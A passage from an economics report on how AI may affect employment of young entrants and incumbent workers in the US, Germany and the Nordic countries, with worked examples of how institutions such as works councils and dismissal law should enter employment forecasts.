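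Lodefalk and colleagues also studied 4.6 million job advertisements to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell clearly relative to others after the rate rise, and any further fall after ChatGPT's release was small enough to be due to chance. AI may therefore have changed whom employers hired more than how many vacancies they advertised.

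The Swedish estimate also has weaknesses. Employment trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI already differed before ChatGPT, although for young workers the earlier difference was in the opposite direction. Swedish law also gives employers a reason to lay off newer staff first, which could explain part of the difference by age.

Finland shows no such pattern. Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis with tax records for private-sector employees up to September 2025. Employment of young workers fell slightly, but by about the same amount in exposed and less exposed occupations. When they compared occupations within the same firm, young people's employment had, if anything, grown more in the exposed ones. The share of employed people in Finland who had recently used AI at work rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025, close to the 36 percent in the most recent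 American survey that Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite.

It is unclear why Finland and Sweden differ. The Swedish study covers public as well as private employers and uses a different exposure index, while the Finnish comparison within firms includes only fairly large firms. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finnish policies and economic structure protected young workers from AI, but Sweden has similar policies, so their explanation would need to identify a more specific difference between the two countries.

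Danish research raises the most serious doubt about the whole approach, because it measures whether workplaces use AI instead of whether they could. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use to employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out changes of more than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs.

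Kauhanen and Rouvinen note in their summary of the earlier version that employment of young Danes fell in exposed occupations. But the decline was not related to whether workplaces had adopted chatbots, so part of the American gap could also be unrelated to AI use.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss any cuts in junior hiring that firms make because they expect AI to do the work soon, or because competitors with AI are taking their customers. The Danish data also end before much of the American gap opened. Within the United States, the decline among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was steepest, at about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most, which suggests that adoption matters. But those states also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on technology firms.

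### Comparing young workers with older ones

Subtracting the gap for older workers from the gap for young ones makes the national estimates somewhat more comparable. This removes anything that helped or harmed exposed occupations equally at all ages, such as the decline of German factory work. In the table, the American figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. All figures are approximate percentage points.

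| | Gap for young workers | Gap for older workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to June 2026 | −18 (ages 22–25) | 0 (ages 35–40) | −18 |
| Germany, to 2025 | −1 (ages 20–29) | +5 (ages 40–64) | −6 |
| Sweden, to early 2025 | −5.5 (ages 22–25) | +1 (over 50) | −7 |
| Finland, to September 2025 | no clear gap | no clear gap | about 0 |

By this measure, Germany no longer looks almost unaffected, because its young workers fell behind older ones by about as much as Sweden's did, even though the German figure includes everyone in their twenties. The American gap between young and older workers is still about three times as large, but it would be about 10 points for workers aged 22 to 30, and it depends on the ADP records.

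This rough calculation is unreliable if something other than AI affected the age groups differently, and the German slump did hit young workers hardest. If it hit them mainly in factory occupations with little AI exposure, the true difference by age is larger than 6 points. Aging can also distort the result. A German hired at 28 in 2022 was 31 in 2025, so a hiring boom in exposed occupations before 2022 would later have raised employment among people in their thirties and lowered it among people in their twenties. The table uses the group aged 40 to 64 because this problem is smaller for that group.

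### Is this the pattern that robots produced in Germany?

The early American response to AI broadly resembles the German response to robots. Robots reduced German factory employment mainly because plants hired fewer young people, while existing workers became more likely to stay. American employers in occupations exposed to AI are now also keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer entry-level workers, even though most can dismiss workers at will and have no works council to consult.

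A new technology can therefore affect entrants more than incumbents even without German institutions. In any country, an employer loses less by leaving a vacancy open than by dismissing someone. Even without severance pay, an employer who dismisses an experienced accountant loses the accountant's knowledge of the firm's clients and systems. Some of what seems peculiar to Germany in the robot era might also have been visible in the United States if the American robot studies had followed individual workers.

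Robots made German incumbents' jobs more secure, but there is no sign that AI has done the same in the United States. Fewer Americans have been leaving their jobs since 2022, but this is true in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. Entrants may also be losing out for a different reason. Robots probably did not take over young people's tasks in particular, whereas AI may be doing so by writing the simple code or first drafts that firms used to give to juniors. If so, the pattern comes from the technology, and we would expect it in any country, whatever its labor law.

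The evidence does little to support the stronger claim about institutions that protecting existing workers shifts the burden onto new entrants. If that were true, young workers should be doing worse relative to older colleagues in Germany than in the United States, but they seem to be doing better. However, this comparison is weak evidence about institutions if German firms have simply been slower to use AI in ways that replace junior workers. In Denmark, where dismissal is easy, chatbots have not harmed existing workers. Employers there reorganized tasks, and some workers who used chatbots moved into better-paid occupations. This is close to what German plants did with robots, but it happened without German job protection.

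Early evidence on AI can't yet show whether the two countries will differ in total employment, where they differed most over robots. Works councils and dismissal law can make a difference only when employers want to dismiss existing workers, and so far few seem to want to do so because of AI. This may be starting to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in California in occupations exposed to AI.

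The current studies would also miss job losses in local services, which accounted for most of the American jobs lost to robots. Comparing accountants with plumbers nationwide can't detect these losses, because a plumber counts as having low AI exposure even if his customers have lost their office jobs. If he loses work as a result, the gap between the two occupations shrinks. To find such losses, researchers would have to compare regions by their initial mix of occupations, as the robot studies did with industries.

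German manufacturing may be the best place to look for an effect of institutions, because it is where IAB sees a warning sign for young workers and where works councils are most common. If councils lead plants to protect existing office staff at the expense of entrants, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI should fall more in plants with a council than in similar plants without one. If AI itself favors experienced workers, young people's employment should fall about equally in both.

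## How should institutions enter a forecast of AI's effect on employment?

Forecasters should use institutions mainly to estimate who will lose work, because the robot studies give better evidence on that than on the total number of jobs. The main German and American projections don't do this. They give job totals by industry or occupation, without distinguishing between workers employers dismiss and people they never hire. The distinction matters most if AI removes jobs quickly, since retirements and resignations can absorb slow losses in either country.

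### The German projection

Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, compared two versions of the German economy over fifteen years, roughly to 2040. In the reference version, existing trends continue. In the AI version, firms in 43 of 63 industries also adopt AI, at one of four speeds. After fifteen years, about 790,000 jobs exist only in the AI version, and about as many exist only in the reference version. Total employment in the AI version is about 50,000 higher than in the reference version in the first year, almost 100,000 lower in the fifth and about 80,000 lower in the tenth.

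In the reference version, the number of people in work in Germany falls by 0.9 million between 2023 and 2040 because the population is aging. The AI version ends at about the same level.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Mönnig, Zika and colleagues, who describe the same projection in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that their model relies on past data, which contain too little about AI to reveal its effects. They therefore had to add those effects themselves. The table shows the largest changes they allowed within fifteen years, in percent.

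| Speed of adoption | Output per worker | Savings on materials and services | Extra demand from new business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Moderate | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Fast | 15 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| Very fast | 20 | 15 | 25 |

The first two effects reduce the need for workers, and the extra demand raises it. After fifteen years, the economy in the AI version is 11.3 percent larger than in the reference version with about the same number of jobs, so output per worker is also about 11.3 percent higher. If output per worker rose by that much but the economy were only 8 percent larger, employment would be 3 percent lower (1.08 ÷ 1.113 = 0.97), a loss of nearly 1.4 million jobs in a country with about 46 million. Zika and colleagues warn that the effect on jobs would be clearly worse if German firms failed to develop new business with AI.

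The projection leaves out works councils, unions and dismissal law. It includes training only as a cost of €1,347 per participant, with 80 percent of employees taking part by the end. Zika and colleagues note that people would have to change jobs more often than in the reference version, because there will be too few young people to fill all the new positions. They don't model what would make these moves easier or harder.

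For this scenario, the omission probably does little harm. A loss of 790,000 jobs over fifteen years averages about 53,000 a year, just over 0.1 percent of all jobs. Far more people than that retire every year. Employers would rarely need to dismiss anyone except where the losses were concentrated, so the difficulty of dismissing workers would hardly matter. It would matter much more if AI spread faster or could do more than in this scenario.

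### American forecasts

The official American projection is also gradual. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, partly because of AI. This is the largest loss of jobs in any occupational group, but it is only 4 percent over ten years. The Bureau expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent.

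The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that productivity and technology will advance much as they did in the past, as it explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. According to its slides, staff use AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to study and then adjust the projections conservatively. The bureau acknowledges that AI could speed up technological progress, but it publishes a single figure for each occupation rather than a range.

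Unions and dismissal rules influence the projection's numbers, although its summary does not mention them. The historical data come from the United States, where most employers can dismiss workers at will and few private-sector workers belong to a union. Extending past trends therefore assumes that these conditions will influence AI's effect on employment much as they influenced the effects of earlier technologies. The German model contains the same unstated assumption about German institutions.

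Some forecasts are far more pessimistic, such as Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, which puts the losses from AI and automation at 10.4 million jobs. This doesn't directly contradict the bureau's gain of 5.9 million, because the bureau's total includes jobs created for all other reasons, such as caring for an aging population.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the uncertainty explicit by asking for predictions about the American economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

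The 69 economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to other causes, such as aging.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Institutions could be one reason, but the researchers did not test this. They told participants that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay the use of AI, and asked about six policies, including retraining. They did not ask participants to compare a workforce that has works councils or strong unions with one that doesn't. The sample is also small, and only a small fraction of invited experts took part.

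### Why a figure per robot does not apply to AI

Forecasters cannot apply Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot to AI, because there is no comparable unit of AI to multiply it by. The robot federation can count machines, but a count of AI subscriptions would not be equivalent, since one employee may use a subscription to write an occasional email and another to process a whole department's invoices.

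AI use is also difficult to observe. Mönnig and colleagues report that about one German firm in four uses AI, but the data don't show how intensively. Zika and colleagues cite a survey which found that most German employees who use AI at work mainly use tools their employer has not officially introduced. A survey of managers could miss much of this use.

According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now ranks occupations using three estimates of what AI could do and two records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The 206 occupations in the highest group include web developers and customer service representatives. The ranking shows where AI can help with or complete more tasks, not which jobs will disappear.

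AI can also spread faster than robots because a firm doesn't have to build a production line around it. American firms took fourteen years to add one robot per 1,000 workers. Mönnig and colleagues report that the share of German firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points in two years. The share of workplaces using AI has almost quadrupled since 2024, according to a more recent article by Arntz, Matthes and Schlenker (listed in IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"*). Reorganizing work around the software can still take years, so these figures may overstate how quickly jobs are changing.

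Robots mainly took over manual and routine work in factories, but Zika and colleagues expect AI to take over mental work as well, much of it in services. They expect demand to fall most for specialists and experts. In an earlier scenario for digital technology without AI, many of the same researchers had expected those groups to gain and less skilled workers to lose.

This could weaken business services, which provided most of the jobs that made up for factory losses in the German robot study. In the AI projection, business support services such as secretarial work and call centers lose about 120,000 jobs, more than any other industry. The categories don't match exactly, because Dauth and colleagues also counted information technology as a business service, and the AI projection has IT and information services gaining about 110,000 jobs. Still, a forecaster can't assume that business services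 will grow with AI as they did with robots.

Even for robots, the number of jobs lost per machine depended on how much money each robot saved, how much customers responded to lower prices, and what else happened in the car industry. Forecasters can still follow the robot studies in distinguishing displacement effects from productivity effects and in tracking incumbent workers and new entrants separately.

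### How turnover can absorb job losses

A firm with 1,000 jobs might lose 80 people a year to retirement and resignation and normally hire 80 replacements. If AI removes 40 jobs in a year, the firm can hire 40 people instead of 80 and dismiss nobody. If AI removes 200, the firm will still have 120 people too many even if it stops hiring, and they must move to new tasks or leave.

With R for the jobs removed in a year and A for the number of people who leave on their own, the calculation is

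surplus workers = R − A if R is larger than A, and otherwise zero.

Who bears the loss of jobs depends on how quickly a firm cuts them. A firm that cuts 40 jobs a year for five years eliminates as many as one that cuts 200 at once, but it may be able to do so by not replacing workers who leave. The whole loss then falls on people it would otherwise have hired.

The calculation is too optimistic if too few people leave the jobs that AI removes. Suppose that 300 of the firm's employees work in the office and 700 in production, that 8 percent of each group leave every year, and that AI removes 40 office jobs in a year but no production jobs. Only 24 office workers leave on their own that year, so another 16 no longer have an office job. Meanwhile, 56 production jobs become vacant. Whether the 16 stay at the firm depends on whether they can do production work and whether the firm must offer them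 those jobs before hiring outsiders.

The table shows the first year under different rules. It assumes that every office worker could learn the vacant jobs.

| Jobs removed | Rule | Existing workers who lose their jobs | Reduction in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Firm fills vacancies from outside | 16 | 24 |
| 40 | Office workers get vacancies first | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | Firm fills vacancies from outside | 176 | 24 |
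| 200 | Office workers get vacancies first | 120 | 80 |
| 200 | Same, and no dismissals | 0 | 80 |

Transfer rules save 16 existing workers' jobs in the slow case and 56 in the fast one, where the firm has only 56 vacancies to offer. In the last row, the firm keeps 120 people it does not need. If it continued to hire nobody and 80 people left every year, the surplus would disappear after another year and a half, during which the firm would pay for about 90 person-years of unneeded work (an average of 60 people for 1.5 years). Job protection can therefore slow a fast adjustment, but the firm pays for the delay, and outsiders wait two and a half years for a vacancy.

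Turnover can also fall when a firm is relying on it to avoid layoffs, because people are less likely to resign when other employers have stopped hiring. If 50 people leave in a year instead of 80, a firm that removes 60 jobs has 10 surplus workers instead of none. A forecast for the whole economy can't assume the normal rate of departures if many firms cut hiring at the same time.

### Which German protections apply to AI

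German law on dismissals, transfers and compensation applies whatever the technology, so an employer who replaces office workers with software has the same duties as one who replaces welders with robots.

The Works Council Modernization Act of 2021 added rights that specifically concern AI, though none of them lets a council forbid it. Employers must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. A council that has to assess an AI system may bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one. The council's say over guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss also applies when AI helps to write those guidelines.

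Councils may get more influence from their older right to a say over monitoring equipment, because most office software records what its users do. An employer may therefore need an agreement with the council before introducing an AI assistant for customer service. The council can use the negotiations to ask for training or job guarantees, though this right does not give it a say over staffing.

A works council's right to a joint decision doesn't cover all use of AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court rejected a council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer had not installed the software and could not see the data, so the right did not apply. Since much AI use begins this way, a council may have little influence until management introduces an official system.

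A bigger limitation is that works councils are much less common in business services and small firms than in the car industry, where they negotiated over robots. Many of the office workers exposed to AI are therefore protected by dismissal law but have no council to help enforce it or negotiate retraining.

In 2025, few employee representatives in workplaces already using AI expected it to eliminate jobs. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), a foundation linked to the German unions, reports survey results that put the share at no more than one in eight in both the private and the public sector. The foundation's researchers suggest that employee representation is an important reason, but the survey covered only workplaces that have it, so it can't show whether workplaces without it did worse.

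Volkswagen shows what a strong works council and union can achieve when losses are large, though AI was not the cause. In December 2024, the company and IG Metall agreed to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without compulsory dismissals. They also agreed to reduce the number of new apprentices from 1,400 to 600 a year. The agreement protected existing workers but left fewer apprenticeships for school leavers, which a forecaster who looked only at dismissals would have missed.

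Works councils could matter more for AI than they did for recent robots. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils raised retention mainly where employers could easily replace their workers, and replacing workers may be getting easier as German employment falls. But their result applies to employers choosing between retraining a current worker and hiring a new one. If AI does the whole job, the employer needs to do neither, and the value of keeping the worker depends on what other work there is for them to do.

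### What American unions have negotiated

American workers can gain similar protections by contract. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won an agreement that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. That year, the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas also negotiated severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for hotel and casino workers who lose their jobs to technology. The writers' contract limits how employers use AI, while the hotel and casino workers' contract lets employers use it but makes each dismissal more expensive, as a German social plan does.

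These agreements cover few of the people most exposed to AI, because union membership is rare among accountants, programmers and office staff in private firms. A unionized employer generally has to bargain over how a new technology affects its workers, while other employers can usually decide alone. Union contracts therefore matter less to a national forecast than the average difference between the two countries' laws, but they could matter a great deal in particular industries.

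### When AI does the other tasks better too

German factories could move workers to new tasks because robots left plenty of work that only people could do. Retraining a welder to maintain robots makes sense as long as robots can't do that work. If AI learned the new tasks as fast as workers did, retraining would no longer protect them.

Suppose an employee costs €50,000 a year and the best work still available for that person is worth v to the employer. Dismissal costs D, including severance and delay, and the employee would otherwise stay for T more years. Ignoring interest and the cost of retraining, the employer saves money by keeping the employee only if

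(€50,000 − v) × T is less than D.

If dismissal costs €20,000 (D) and the employee's work is worth €45,000 a year (v), the employer loses €5,000 a year by keeping the employee. Waiting for the employee to retire is then cheaper than dismissal if retirement is less than four years away. If AI can do the remaining work for €10,000 a year, v falls to €10,000 and the yearly loss rises to €40,000. Waiting is then cheaper only if retirement is less than six months away, so the same dismissal law protects the worker for a much shorter time.

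People could still find work in such an economy, because computing power would be limited and firms would use it first where it was worth most. But the remaining jobs might not pay today's wages. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within twenty years. Economic growth rises from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year while wages collapse. Taxes, public benefits and the ownership of companies would then affect most people's incomes far more than a works council could.

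Forecasters disagree widely about how soon anything like this could happen. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Everyone who wrote the update also thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and employers might take much longer to use it.

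Other estimates are much later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey took place in 2023, before most of the recent progress, and its dates were already much earlier than those in the previous survey. Economists surveyed more recently by Karger and colleagues still considered rapid progress by 2030 unlikely.

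Institutions could explain some of the gap between the survey's two dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, since laws, contracts and customs could keep people in jobs that AI is able to do. But the gap doesn't measure their effect, because people may also have found it harder to imagine every occupation disappearing.

### What a forecast should report

A useful forecast would give separate figures for incumbents and entrants. For incumbents, it would estimate how many lose their jobs, how many move to other work in the same firm, and what happens to their pay. For entrants, it would estimate how far hiring falls in exposed occupations and where the people who would have been hired go instead. A fall in hiring can also leave a firm with fewer experienced staff years later. If the example firm hires 40 people a year instead of 80, it trains 400 fewer people over a decade.

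The forecast should also state how fast jobs disappear, because averaging over different speeds can hide the harm. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI removes 40 jobs from the firm in a year and a 20 percent chance that it removes 200. The average is 72, fewer than the 80 people who leave anyway, so a forecaster who used the average would expect no surplus workers. But there is a 20 percent chance of 120 surplus workers, so the expected surplus is 24. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI's effect on shared knowledge, recommends reporting such branches and what determines them instead of one headline number, and this advice also suits employment forecasts.

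Institutions can then enter as a range for each speed. For works councils, the robot evidence provides a starting point. The effect on retention in an industry is roughly

share of workers with a council × effect of a council.

Findeisen and colleagues estimated that when a plant adopted its first robots, having a council raised retention by about 4 percentage points over three years. If councils had the same effect when firms adopt AI, they would raise average retention by about 2.8 points among makers of capital and durable goods, where 70 percent of workers have a council, and by 1.1 points in business services, where 28 percent do. The low end of the forecast range for this effect should be zero, because councils made no visible difference where workers were hard to replace. The high end is harder to set, because no one has measured what councils do when a firm cuts a fifth of its jobs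 at once.

For total employment, a forecaster has less reason to assume that Germany will do better than the United States. The robot studies did not establish that German institutions protected total employment, so the forecast should show results with and without that effect. It should also account separately for differences in demand, exports and the mix of industries, to avoid attributing their effects to institutions.

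Forecasters can update their choice of branch using data that both countries already collect. As long as an occupation loses fewer jobs each year than the number of workers who leave it, employers can make most of the adjustment by hiring fewer people. Once job losses exceed departures, estimates based on the slow case will understate the risk to current workers, even if total employment has hardly changed so far.
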